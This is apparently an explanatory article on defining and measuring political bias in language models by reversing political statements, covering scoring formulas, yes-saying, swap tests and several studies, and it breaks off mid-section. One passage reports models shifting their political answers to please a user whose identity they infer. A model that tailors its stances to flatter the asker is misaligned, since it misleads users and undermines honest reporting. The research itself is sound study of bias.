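# Defining political bias in language models by reversing political statements, and the limits of that definition

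## What it means to reverse a political statement

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People use language models to look things up, summarise the news and draft arguments, and a lean towards one political side could affect all of these uses. Researchers call this lean political bias but disagree on how to define it. A model has no voting record or party membership to check, and its answer to a single question reveals very little.

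Some researchers compare a language model's answers in pairs. Under the *reversal definition*, a model is politically biased if its response to a political statement differs systematically from its response to the statement's political opposite. A difference is systematic if it runs in the same direction across many pairs, so one odd answer does not make a model biased.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, derive this definition from political science, which treats an ideology as a coherent, stable set of political ideas. A model that argues for both sides of the spectrum has no fixed place on a left–right scale, so they do not count it as biased. In their tests, a model that agrees with both a statement and its reversal shows no bias on that statement. They use a formula to convert the shares of agreement and disagreement into a score.

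The *stance* of a response is whether it agrees with a statement, disagrees with it or stays neutral. Because most models answer in sentences, researchers often use a second language model, called a *grader model*, to score the responses, for instance by labelling each one with a stance. A *base model* has been trained only to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned model* has also been trained to answer users, as chatbots have. Faulborn and colleagues concede that asking a base model questions may be a poor way to measure its bias, because it wasn't trained to answer them.

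### Three ways to turn a statement round

Someone who asks for the reverse of "The government should raise taxes on high incomes" could mean at least three different sentences, which have different logical relations to the original.

| Version | Example | Could a coherent person agree with this and the original? | Could a coherent person disagree with both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The government should not raise taxes on high incomes. | No | No |
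| Semantic opposite | The government should lower taxes on high incomes. | No | Yes: someone who would leave the rates alone |
| Political opposite | People who work hard should keep more of what they earn, so that they can invest and create jobs. | Yes: someone who wants cuts for most workers and a rise at the top | Yes: someone who thinks current taxes are about right |

The *negation* adds "not" and denies exactly what the original asserts. If "should not" is read as a plain denial, one of the two statements must be right. The *semantic opposite* changes a key word, such as "raise" to "lower", so someone who prefers the status quo can reject both statements. The *political opposite* is what the other side would actually say. In the example, it replaces the government and high incomes with hard work and jobs. Political opponents usually do argue from different concerns like this, but the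 two statements can then both be true.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, wrote negations and semantic opposites for 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. One Polish item, for example, calls for higher taxes on top earners. Native speakers produced each negation by inserting their language's word for "not". For the semantic opposite, they first tried to change the main verb, then the central adjective. If neither worked, they made the smallest change that would invert the meaning. The researchers dropped three questions from the Hungarian questionnaire because the annotator found no suitable opposite.

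Faulborn and colleagues used a looser procedure to produce political opposites. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each of 89 statements and asked for a version that reflected the opposite side of the political spectrum. This request did not require a logical negation. For example, one original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who need not "bother with parliament and elections". GPT-4 reversed this to say that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people through elections. Because GPT-4 changed "good" to "crucial", a reader who thinks such cooperation is desirable but not crucial could reject both statements.

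One of the researchers read all 178 rewrites, including a second set that changed only the wording. GPT-4 had failed to reverse the political meaning in one case, and a second request fixed it. This is reassuring about political direction, but it is little evidence of whether the two statements in a pair could both be true, which the procedure never ruled out. The purpose was to see whether a model would take up the other side's view of the same issue. A sentence the other side might recognise as its own is arguably more useful for that than the original with a "not" added.

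### Two meanings of "consistency"

Suppose a model agrees with the statement that the government should raise taxes on high incomes, and still agrees when "not" is added. The model has contradicted itself, but it has responded to both sides in the same way, which is *equal treatment*, so a test based on the reversal definition finds no bias in this pair.

A second model agrees with the original and disagrees with the negation, as a person with a view on taxes would. This is *logical consistency*, which means giving opposite answers to contradictory statements. If the model keeps favouring the same political side on other issues, the reversal definition counts it as biased because of this consistency.

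A model that can only answer "agree" or "disagree" cannot pass both tests on a statement and its negation. It can avoid the conflict if it is allowed to give a neutral answer to both, or to lay out the case for each side without endorsing either. The conflict also weakens as the reversed statement moves further from strict negation. A model that rejects both "raise" and "lower" may favour current rates, and one that agrees with both a statement and a political opposite may not have contradicted itself.

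When "inconsistency under reversal" describes political bias, it means that the model's response changes with the political side, not that the model contradicts itself. The model that agreed with both tax statements is consistent in this sense because it gave both sides the same response.

Published work uses the word "consistency" in two nearly opposite senses, which is needlessly confusing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses it to mean equal treatment. Its measure of "sentiment consistency" compares the rhetoric and framing of a model's responses to politically paired requests, and its "helpfulness consistency" compares how much substantive help the model gives. Faulborn and colleagues call a model ideological only if its political ideas are somewhat consistent with one another, so under their definition a model that lacks this consistency is not biased.

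Ceron and colleagues require opposite answers to a statement and its negation, but they treat this as part of "reliability". They use "consistency" only for taking the same stance on related policies. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "consistency" to mean that a model's stance stays the same when the researcher prompts it differently. Stances stayed the same in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. That figure doesn't measure whether the models treated left and right alike, since a model could keep the same one-sided stance however it was prompted.

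### Yes-saying and the balanced questionnaire

Long before anyone tested chatbots, survey researchers were reversing statements to deal with acquiescence bias, or *yes-saying*, which is some people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. One explanation is that respondents are reluctant to contradict the authority they assume is behind the questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick, who put the effect at around 10%.

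The habit of agreeing with statements can produce a false political profile on a questionnaire. If agreement counts as left-wing on all ten statements, a person who says yes to everything scores as far left, whatever that person believes. A balanced questionnaire rewords five of the statements so that agreement counts as right-wing. The same person then gets five points in each direction and lands in the middle. For people who are only somewhat prone to saying yes, the errors roughly cancel as long as the habit is about equally strong in both directions.

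Researchers can also measure yes-saying directly, by giving each respondent one of two opposite wordings at random. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalyses and repeats one such experiment. Some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump in 2016, and others judged the claim that he did not. Without yes-saying, the share who accept the first claim should match the share who reject the second. In the original survey, from December 2020, the gap between these shares averaged 14.7 percentage points across such questions. It was 11.7 points in a repeat on the same online platform in August 2025, and 4.9 points in a repeat on a better-quality panel.

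Krosnick's 10% is therefore a rough guide at best, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on who is answering. On the weaker platform, people who reported postgraduate degrees seemed the most prone to yes-saying, contrary to decades of survey findings. The pattern did not appear on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. They recommend assigning the two wordings at random or, better, showing both and asking which is more likely to be true.

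Braun tested whether five language models released in 2024 and early 2025 had learned the same habit from human writing, and found that in English they tended to answer "no" instead. Braun asked the models the same questions about legal texts in several forms, some with two neutral options and others with a yes or a no. In English, switching from neutral options to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question was whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still gave more "no"-type answers than in the neutral form. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

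These numbers are for legal clauses, which differ greatly from statements about tax policy, so they may not carry over to political statements. There is still reason to balance a questionnaire, because if all its statements lean the same way politically, a tendency to answer "no" distorts the result just as a tendency to answer "yes" does.

Survey researchers treat a person's agreement with both a statement and its reverse as noise, and they use reversed items to remove that noise and measure the person's underlying view. Under the reversal definition, however, the same answers from a model are a sign that it has no political lean.

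### The swap test in software

The other source of the method is software testing, where testers often do not know the right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking how two answers relate to each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network nobody can easily verify the route, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The shortest distance has to be the same in both directions, so if the two results differ, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true distance.

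Chen and colleagues state that swapping the start and destination is a valid test only if every link runs both ways. In a city with one-way streets, the trip back may be longer, so a difference between the two answers isn't evidence of an error. Every swap test depends on a similar assumption about what should stay the same.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) applied the idea to discrimination. In its main example, the test of a loan program changes only the applicant's race, keeps income, savings and everything else fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. This doesn't require knowing whether the applicant deserved the loan. The method also catches unfairness that a comparison of group averages would miss. Suppose the software approves a random 30% of applicants of one race and the 30% with the most savings of another. The approval rates are equal, but some applicants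 would get a different decision if their race were different.

Galhotra and colleagues note that discrimination in their sense is not necessarily bad. Software that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs should respond to the differences between them. The test detects that a feature affects the output, but people have to decide whether it should.

Because language models answer in prose, testers compare some property of the responses instead of requiring them to be identical. In one test from *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), a "male nurse" praised for patient care becomes a "female nurse", and the sentiment and tone of the response should stay the same.

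Some changes to an input, though, should change the output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) use separate tests for the two cases when checking programs that rate the sentiment of a text. An *invariance* test makes a change that should not affect the rating, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline. A *directional expectation* test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive. Google's commercial tool failed the place-name test in 20.8% of cases and the test with added insults in 34.6%.

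These two kinds of test correspond almost exactly to the two senses of consistency. If consistency means equal treatment, reversing a political statement is an invariance test, and the response should stay the same. Under logical consistency, it is a directional test, and the stance should flip. The same two responses can pass one test and fail the other, so researchers have to choose which result to expect before they run the test. That choice depends on how they think a good model should respond to a political statement.

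A statement's politics are also harder to isolate than race in the loan example. A tester can change the race entry on a loan application and leave everything else the same, but reversing a political statement requires changing its wording. The model may then respond differently because of the wording rather than the politics, just as people react differently to "forbid" and "not allow".

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often rewording causes trouble in ordinary language tests. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 swap tests on three language models, some expecting the same output and some expecting a flip, and the models failed 18% of them on average. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for example because a paraphrase had accidentally changed the meaning or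 because two different outputs were both acceptable.

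## Bias as a difference between answers to a statement and its political opposite

To test for ideology as Faulborn and colleagues understand it, a researcher has to ask a model about many issues, to see whether its answers fit together, and word the questions in several ways, to see whether the answers stay consistent. The researcher also has to give the model the chance to argue for the other side. Faulborn and colleagues score economic and cultural issues separately because research on the American public suggests that two left–right scales describe people's views better than one.

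### The formula

For each statement, two of the researchers first decided whether agreement is the left-wing or the right-wing answer. This sorts the statements into a left group and a right group, and each group gets its own score:

*side score = share of answers that agree − share of answers that disagree*

The shares are out of all answers that agree, disagree or stay neutral. Answers that have nothing to do with the statement don't count. A neutral answer adds to neither share, so it pulls the side score towards zero. The total then combines the two groups:

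*total bias = (right score − left score) / 2*

The total ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The paper's text describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but its equation uses the order given here, which is the only one that fits the signs.

A model is given every statement in three versions: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and the political opposite. For the political opposite, the labels "agree" and "disagree" are swapped, so that each label stands for the same political position in all three versions. For example, if the original is left-wing and a model agrees with its right-wing opposite, that answer counts as a "disagree" in the left group.

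A model that always sides with the left agrees with a left-wing statement and its rewording and disagrees with the opposite. Answers to the opposite are swapped, so this disagreement counts as a third "agree", and the model's left score is +1. Given a right-wing statement, the model disagrees with the original and the rewording and agrees with the opposite, which counts as a third "disagree", so its right score is −1. Subtracting the left score from the right score and halving the result gives a total of (−1 − 1)/2 = −1.

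A model that agrees with everything gets two "agrees" and one swapped "disagree" on every statement, whichever side the statement takes. The score for each side is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, and the total is 0.

### Why yes-saying cancels out

The same thing happens with a milder habit of saying yes. Call a statement right-worded if agreement is the right-wing answer, and left-worded if agreement is the left-wing answer. Let L be the model's political leaning, with positive numbers for the right, and let y be its yes-tendency. If the two simply add up, then:

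*net agreement with right-worded statements = L + y*

*net agreement with left-worded statements = −L + y*

Subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result gives L. The yes-tendency y cancels because it adds the same amount to both numbers. It also cancels when it is negative, which matters because Braun found a tendency to answer "no" in English.

The swapped labels change the side scores but not this result. In each group, two versions raise the side score by y and the swapped one lowers it by y. This averages to y/3 on both sides, which the subtraction removes. The last row of the table shows a model with both a leaning and a habit.

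| Respondent | Left score | Right score | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure partisan of the left | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agrees with everything | +1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Disagrees with everything | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Leans left by 0.3, with a yes-tendency of 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applies the same algebra to personality and risk questionnaires. (David Garcia also co-authored *Only a Little to the Left*.) In its model, half the difference between a respondent's answers to ordinary and reversed items estimates the trait, and half the sum estimates the habit of favouring one end of the scale. The political formula keeps only the first quantity, but the second is also useful, because half the sum of the two side scores is a third of the yes-tendency. In the last row of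 the table, half the sum is 0.1, and tripling it gives the yes-tendency of 0.3.

Models' tendency to give similar answers regardless of what a statement says can be very strong. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with about 21,000 people. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to reject the reversed item "I keep my cool". Among people, answers to ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated for all five personality traits (−0.69 to −0.82). Among models, the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed with the ordinary items tended to agree with the reversed ones too. Five models gave the same number in answer to every item. This tendency accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

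That test did not cover politics, and its percentages describe how models differ from one another. They would look much the same if all 56 models shared a strong trait, because a shared trait adds nothing to the differences between them. So the result doesn't imply that 81–90% of any measured political lean is an artefact. It does mean that a questionnaire without reversed items can appear to rank models by their views when it is actually ranking them by their answering habits.

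### What the subtraction leaves behind

The yes-tendency y cancels only if it is equal for right-worded and left-worded statements. Suppose a model has no political leaning, but its y is 0.4 for right-worded statements and 0.2 for left-worded ones. Half the difference, 0.1, stays in the total, so the model looks slightly right-wing. Swapping the labels doesn't remove this error, because the political opposite of a left-worded statement is right-worded and so has the higher y.

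Whether this is an error is debatable. A model that agrees more readily with right-wing claims is close to what most people mean by a right-leaning model. The 0.1 is misleading only if the extra agreement has a non-political cause, for example if the right-worded statements are milder or easier to accept.

The reversed versions do help when the habit depends on the issue. The left-worded originals might be mostly about welfare and the right-worded ones mostly about crime, and a model might be readier to say yes about welfare whichever side a statement takes. Without reversed versions, half of that difference in readiness would end up in the total. Faulborn and colleagues use two versions in the original direction and one reversed, which reduces the share to a sixth. Pairing each original with a single opposite would reduce it to zero, but the extra rewording is there to show whether a change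 of wording alone alters the answer.

The derivation also assumes that yes-saying can always raise a model's agreement. But a far-left model that already agrees with every left-worded statement cannot agree with them more often. If yes-saying raises its net agreement with right-worded statements from −1 to −0.6, its score becomes −0.8 when its true leaning is −1. Yes-saying therefore moves the scores of strongly partisan models closer to zero, but cannot move them past it.

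### The experiment

Faulborn and colleagues took some of their 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The rest are political items from a joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to measure social and political attitudes. Faulborn and colleagues trust these items more because the makers of the Political Compass Test have published little about how they developed or tested theirs. Some of the test's items are also loaded, and others are irrelevant, such as one about astrology.

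The researchers combined each version of a statement with ten *prefixes*, or instructions to the model. In some prefixes, they asked for a response or an opinion, with or without "please". In others, they asked whether the statement was true, added an emotional appeal, addressed the model by name or demanded a number from 1 to 5. One of the ten prefixes was blank. Three versions and ten prefixes make 30 prompts per statement. The researchers ran each prompt three times on each of eleven models, which gave 88,110 responses.

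Four of the eleven were base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The other seven were instruction-tuned models, five from the same three families plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Since nearly all the prompts allowed free text, the researchers needed a grader model to turn the answers into stances. An off-the-shelf classifier did poorly, so they trained their own on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated. They checked it against 264 other answers, which two of them had labelled independently before settling their differences. It reached an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines how often a classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

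That figure applies only to answers on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. The researchers dropped the rest, about a third of the data. If the dropped answers were mostly hedged, which seems plausible, leaving them out would make the models look more partisan than they are.

The classifier's remaining errors are less worrying. It was wrong about 14% of the answers it labelled "disagree" and 4% of those it labelled "agree", so it leaned slightly towards "disagree". If this lean was equally strong for left-worded and right-worded statements, the subtraction removes it, just as it removes a model's general tendency to disagree.

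### What they found

None of the eleven models was clearly on the right. In all three open families, the instruction-tuned versions were further left than the base versions, which suggests that the lean comes largely from instruction tuning rather than the initial training text. Model size, measured in parameters, made little difference. The most biased models were about halfway between the centre and the far left on both scales, so the researchers don't regard any of them as extremist.

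The base models scored near zero, but with wide confidence intervals. The classifier had labelled many of their answers as unrelated or with low confidence, which left fewer to count. Their scores are therefore much weaker evidence of balance than GPT-4's score, which was also fairly close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly to the left.

The measured bias also depended on the questionnaire. Compared with the items from the values surveys, the Political Compass Test exaggerated the overall bias of GPT-3.5 and the cultural bias of three other models. The two sources produced similar but not identical rankings of the models, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones. An unequal number of left-worded and right-worded items can't explain the difference in measured bias, because the formula calculates the shares for each side separately. Faulborn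 and colleagues attributed the difference to framing. GPT-3.5, for instance, agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect support and that government should make sure everyone is provided for.

For base models, the prefix could change whether they appeared left-wing or right-wing. The smaller Llama 2 base model appeared moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted to "please respond". Testing only one of these prefixes could therefore have led to a wrong conclusion. No prefix made an instruction-tuned model appear right-wing, although GPT-3.5's score varied a lot.

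Asking for a number from 1 to 5 was particularly unreliable. For eight of the eleven models, the result was far from the average result for the other prefixes, and the direction of the difference varied. One small Falcon model looked more right-wing, while a Llama 2 chat model looked more left-wing. Many earlier studies had relied on this kind of forced answer.

### Newer models

The newest of these models is a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, so the individual scores are now mostly of historical interest. Later studies have applied parts of the method to more recent models.

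In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) applied the formula to eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. All eight scored left of centre, with economic scores from −0.57 to −0.92 and social scores from −0.25 to −0.81. The economic scores are further from zero than any that Faulborn and colleagues found, but the two studies' scores are not comparable because Löhr and colleagues used only the Political Compass Test and made the models choose between "agree" and "disagree". For example, a model that would agree with half the left-worded statements and stay neutral on the rest has a left score of 0.5 if it may be neutral, but could score 1 if it may not.

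Löhr and colleagues also left out the reversed versions. Their subtraction still removes a tendency to say yes that is equally strong for left-worded and right-worded items. But the two groups of items cover different issues, so if a model is more inclined to say yes on some issues than on others, half of the resulting difference between the groups stays in the score.

Adding up the Political Compass Test's items without correcting for their direction creates another problem, because agreeing with every item moves a respondent to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the test's 62 items by hand and counted 36 right-worded and 20 left-worded ones. On their scale from −2 to +2, a respondent who mildly agrees with everything scores about 0.26 to the right. All six models they tested in April 2026 scored on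 the left, and they argue that the imbalance strengthens this finding, since a tendency to agree would have pushed the models to the right.

That argument works only if the models tend to answer yes. If they tend to answer no, as Braun's did on legal texts, the imbalance moves their scores to the left. But a respondent who strongly disagreed with all 62 items would score only about −0.52. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between −1.10 and −1.23, much further left than a tendency to answer no could explain by itself. Only Llama 4 Maverick's score on this test, −0.42, could in principle be an artefact of that tendency, although the model also leaned left on the study's two other questionnaires.

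Recent models do seem to shift towards whichever side a political prompt takes. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models opposed claims about ten contested topics. On immigration, for example, one prompt might stress pressure on public services and another the contribution to economic growth. The answers were scored so that a model with a fixed view would get the same result from both sets, but the results differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the prompts. This average includes free-text answers, and the opposed claims are separate arguments rather than strict reversals, so a model could reasonably accept some of both. Still, a test that used only one set would have rated the same models quite differently depending on which set it used.

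Models can also reject most proposals from both sides. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss referendums, and two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A model that rejects 90% of the proposals from each side has two side scores of −0.8 and a total of 0. That total seems right as a measure of left–right bias. Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change, which is arguably also a political attitude, but this formula cannot detect it.

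The formula does not account for a model that adapts its answers to the person asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence saying the user was a conservative Republican, five of the six models moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. GPT-5 went from about −1.07 to +0.47. On a larger set of survey questions, saying the user was a progressive Democrat barely changed the answers. When the researchers gave no identity and asked which answer the user wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer.

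A model that adjusts its answers to please a user who seems progressive will say yes to left-worded statements and no to right-worded ones, and every one of those answers counts towards a left-wing score. In the derivation, this is a yes-tendency that differs between the two sides. Adding reversed versions doesn't help, because the model can distinguish the left-wing version from the right-wing one. The remedy is to vary who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tried this with a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" on 30 highly partisan questions. Answers to the student were indistinguishable from the default, and answers to the other two were only slightly further right, so the left lean does not seem to come only from the model adjusting its answers to please academics.

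### The case for the definition

The reversal definition is attractive mainly because it requires few assumptions and no reference population. A common alternative compares a model's answers with those of real voters. Törnberg and Schimmel did this in another part of their study, using the answers that Democrats and Republicans gave to American surveys between 2017 and 2021. On such a measure, a model's bias can change because public opinion changes, and researchers can infer little about one country from the result for another. The reversal score depends only on the statements and the model's answers to them, so researchers can also use it where no good survey exists.

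The test also doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right. A researcher who wants higher taxes and one who wants lower taxes can run it on the same pairs and get the same number. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" throughout would change only the sign. Swap tests in software have the same advantage, but it matters even more in politics, because the people who would have to supply the right answers take sides themselves.

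Researchers still have to decide which side each statement is on. Faulborn and colleagues' two annotators labelled the statements separately, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). That is good, but they still disagreed about some statements. A wrong label makes an answer count for the wrong side. If a tenth of the labels in each group were wrong, a pure partisan of the left would score −0.8 instead of −1. Such mistakes shrink a partisan's score, but they would reverse its sign only if they affected more than half the statements.

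## Reversal as a test of whether a model holds a position at all

Faulborn and colleagues count a model that agrees with every statement and every reversal as unbiased. Ceron and colleagues would say that this model has no position on the policies, because they credit a model with a position only if its answer flips when the statement is reversed. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably reacting to something other than the policy, such as a particular word or the order of the answer options.

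### Bias and worldview

Ceron and colleagues distinguish *political bias* from a *political worldview*. A model is biased if it has a reliable preference on even one policy, where "reliable" means that the preference survives changes in wording. A worldview also requires the preferences to fit together, either within a policy area such as migration or along the left–right scale. A model that reliably supports a minimum wage but has no stable stance on anything else is biased but has no worldview. (Other researchers use the word differently. For Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, a worldview is a set of beliefs about what reality is like, such as whether the world is safe.)

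Ceron and colleagues count a single preference as bias because they are concerned with representation. The public holds a range of views on the minimum wage, and a model that always takes one side reflects only part of that range. Under the reversal definition, one such preference would not count as bias by itself.

### Five tests for each statement

Each of the 239 statements from voting advice applications had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a semantic opposite. The researchers put English translations of all of them into six instructions, such as a request to classify the statement as "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. They repeated every prompt with the two answer options swapped, for a total of 17,208 prompts. Each model answered each prompt 30 times. There was no neutral option, and the researchers dropped unclear answers.

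They judged a model's politics only on statements that passed all five of these tests:

- The 30 answers to a prompt clearly favour one stance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers has to exclude both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes about 22 matching answers out of 30. A model that tossed a coin would manage this less than 2% of the time.
- The paraphrases get the same stance as the original.
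- Swapping the answer options leaves the stance unchanged.
- The negation gets the opposite stance.
- The semantic opposite also gets the opposite stance.

Only the negation and the semantic opposite can detect a model that gives the same answer to everything. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found such a model in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. They gave the base version of OLMo, an open model, 60 political questions with a Swiss politician's answers, and asked it to predict the same politician's answer to one more. It predicted "no" all 1,222 times, across all the politicians and questions, so its answers were perfectly stable but had nothing to do with the questions.

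A consistency filter that doesn't reverse statements can let through models that tend to agree with whatever they are shown. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and kept only the stances that stayed sufficiently consistent across seven prompts, but it did not reverse any posts. One model, DictaLM, never opposed any political group. Osman and colleagues suspect that it has a general tendency to agree, which their filter could not remove.

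### How often models flip

To compare models with people, Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 of the statements, each with a paraphrase, its negation and its semantic opposite, and asked for their own views. They then used Cohen's kappa to measure how often a respondent gave the same answer to two versions of a statement, after allowing for chance:

*kappa = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)*

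Suppose someone agrees with 25 of the 50 originals and flips every answer on the negations. No answers match, so the observed share of matches is 0. Two unrelated sets of answers that are each half "agree" and half "disagree" would match half the time, so the expected share is 0.5. Kappa is then (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. The ideal score is +1 for paraphrases and −1 for reversals, and 0 means the two sets of answers are unrelated.

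| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Semantic opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students (average) | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama-2-70B handled paraphrases about as well as the students, but its scores on reversals were about half as strong as theirs. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on the reversal tests. The students' reversal scores also fell short of −1, partly because someone who prefers the status quo can reject both a statement and its semantic opposite.

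These numbers may exaggerate the gap between models and people, because a respondent who flips every answer scores −1 only if they agree with exactly half the originals. Someone who agrees with 42 of the 50 and flips every answer would score just −0.37, about the same as Llama-2-70B. *DeflectBench* (2026) shows the same effect in a reliability check on whether responses contained a fallacy. Kappa was 0.91 for a model that produced fallacies about half the time, but only about 0.3 for two models that almost always did, although the gradings of their responses rarely differed.

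Most of the models Ceron and colleagues tested did agree more often than they disagreed, at least on the statements that passed the tests. But the researchers also counted how many statements passed each test, which avoids the problem with kappa, and the models again did worse on reversals than on paraphrases. The models' failure to reverse their answers is therefore real, although kappa is a poor measure of its size.

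### Biases without a worldview

On the statements that passed every test, all six models matched left-leaning parties best. Right-leaning parties rejected more of the statements than other parties, so a tendency to reject statements could make a model look right-wing. The researchers therefore analysed the statements each model rejected separately. Even on these, Llama-2-70B's match was 10% with left-leaning parties, compared with 5% for centre parties and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. They consider the left lean well established only for the two largest models, Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5.

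The lean appeared only in some policy areas. The medium-sized and large models favoured a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection, but most of them also favoured law and order, usually a right-wing cause. They had no clear stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview across policy areas.

### Newer models

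These models are now several generations old, and newer ones reverse their answers much more dependably when a statement is reversed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 24 political issues and then reversed each question. For example, one question asked whether Russia was "justified" in starting its 2022 campaign against Ukraine, and its reversal asked whether Russia was "unjustified". The model's underlying stance stayed the same in 189 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. GPT-4o and DeepSeek never changed sides, GPT-5 changed sides on two issues, and the small Mistral 7B on eight.

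Some of the 27 changes may not be failures. One question was whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land, and a person could coherently say yes both to that and to its reversal, whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs.

Small models still have trouble with the word "not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), open models endorsed the proposed action in a set of moral dilemmas 24% of the time. When the statement about the action contained a "not", their answers implied that they endorsed the same action 77% of the time. If the models had taken the "not" into account, the second figure would have been close to the first.

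### Does a missing flip mean there is no position?

A model can fail to change its answer when a statement is reversed because it mishandles the negation, whatever its position. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) added a negation to questions that models had already answered correctly. The models changed their answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases. The unchanged answers evidently came from a failure to process language, not from a lack of knowledge. The same failure could occur when a model has a clear preference about a policy.

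A habit of favouring one answer can also hide a position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest mismatch, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, mainly because it favoured the word "no" in both cases. But its ratings of the actions on numerical scales stayed fairly stable across 24 versions of the task and were close to the average of all the models. So Sonnet had a stance on these dilemmas that its yes/no answers obscured. Turning on reasoning moved the mismatch 0.70 closer to zero.

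Huang's results also give Ceron and colleagues some support. When a model's ratings strongly favoured one course of action, its yes/no answers flipped when the wording was reversed, and the mismatches were largest where the ratings were nearly tied. A missing flip is therefore reasonable evidence that a model's position is weak, but much weaker evidence that it has no position, especially if the model tends strongly toward one answer.

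A proper flip does not rule out a response habit either. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off showed almost no mismatch between the two questions (−0.08), but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model leaned by 0.42 towards whichever label stood for the affirmative answer.

Osman and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes when they read 90 answers from 30 cases in which a model's stance had varied between prompts. Of these answers, 22 expressed only weak agreement or disagreement, ten addressed a side issue, and nine cited a lack of context in the post. The grader model had mislabelled three of the answers.

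A model can show a stable political lean even when its individual answers are unstable. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), rewording the prompt sometimes flipped smaller models' votes on individual motions, but each model's overall ideological pattern stayed the same. Researchers don't always have to discard unstable answers to find a lean, because random errors tend to average out over many motions, although a habit of saying yes or no does not.

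### Positions under argument

In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested whether 12 models kept their stances on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test when given arguments for and against them. They presented each statement on its own, then with an argument for it, and then negated, with an argument for the negation. They called a stance stable if the model kept it in all three versions.

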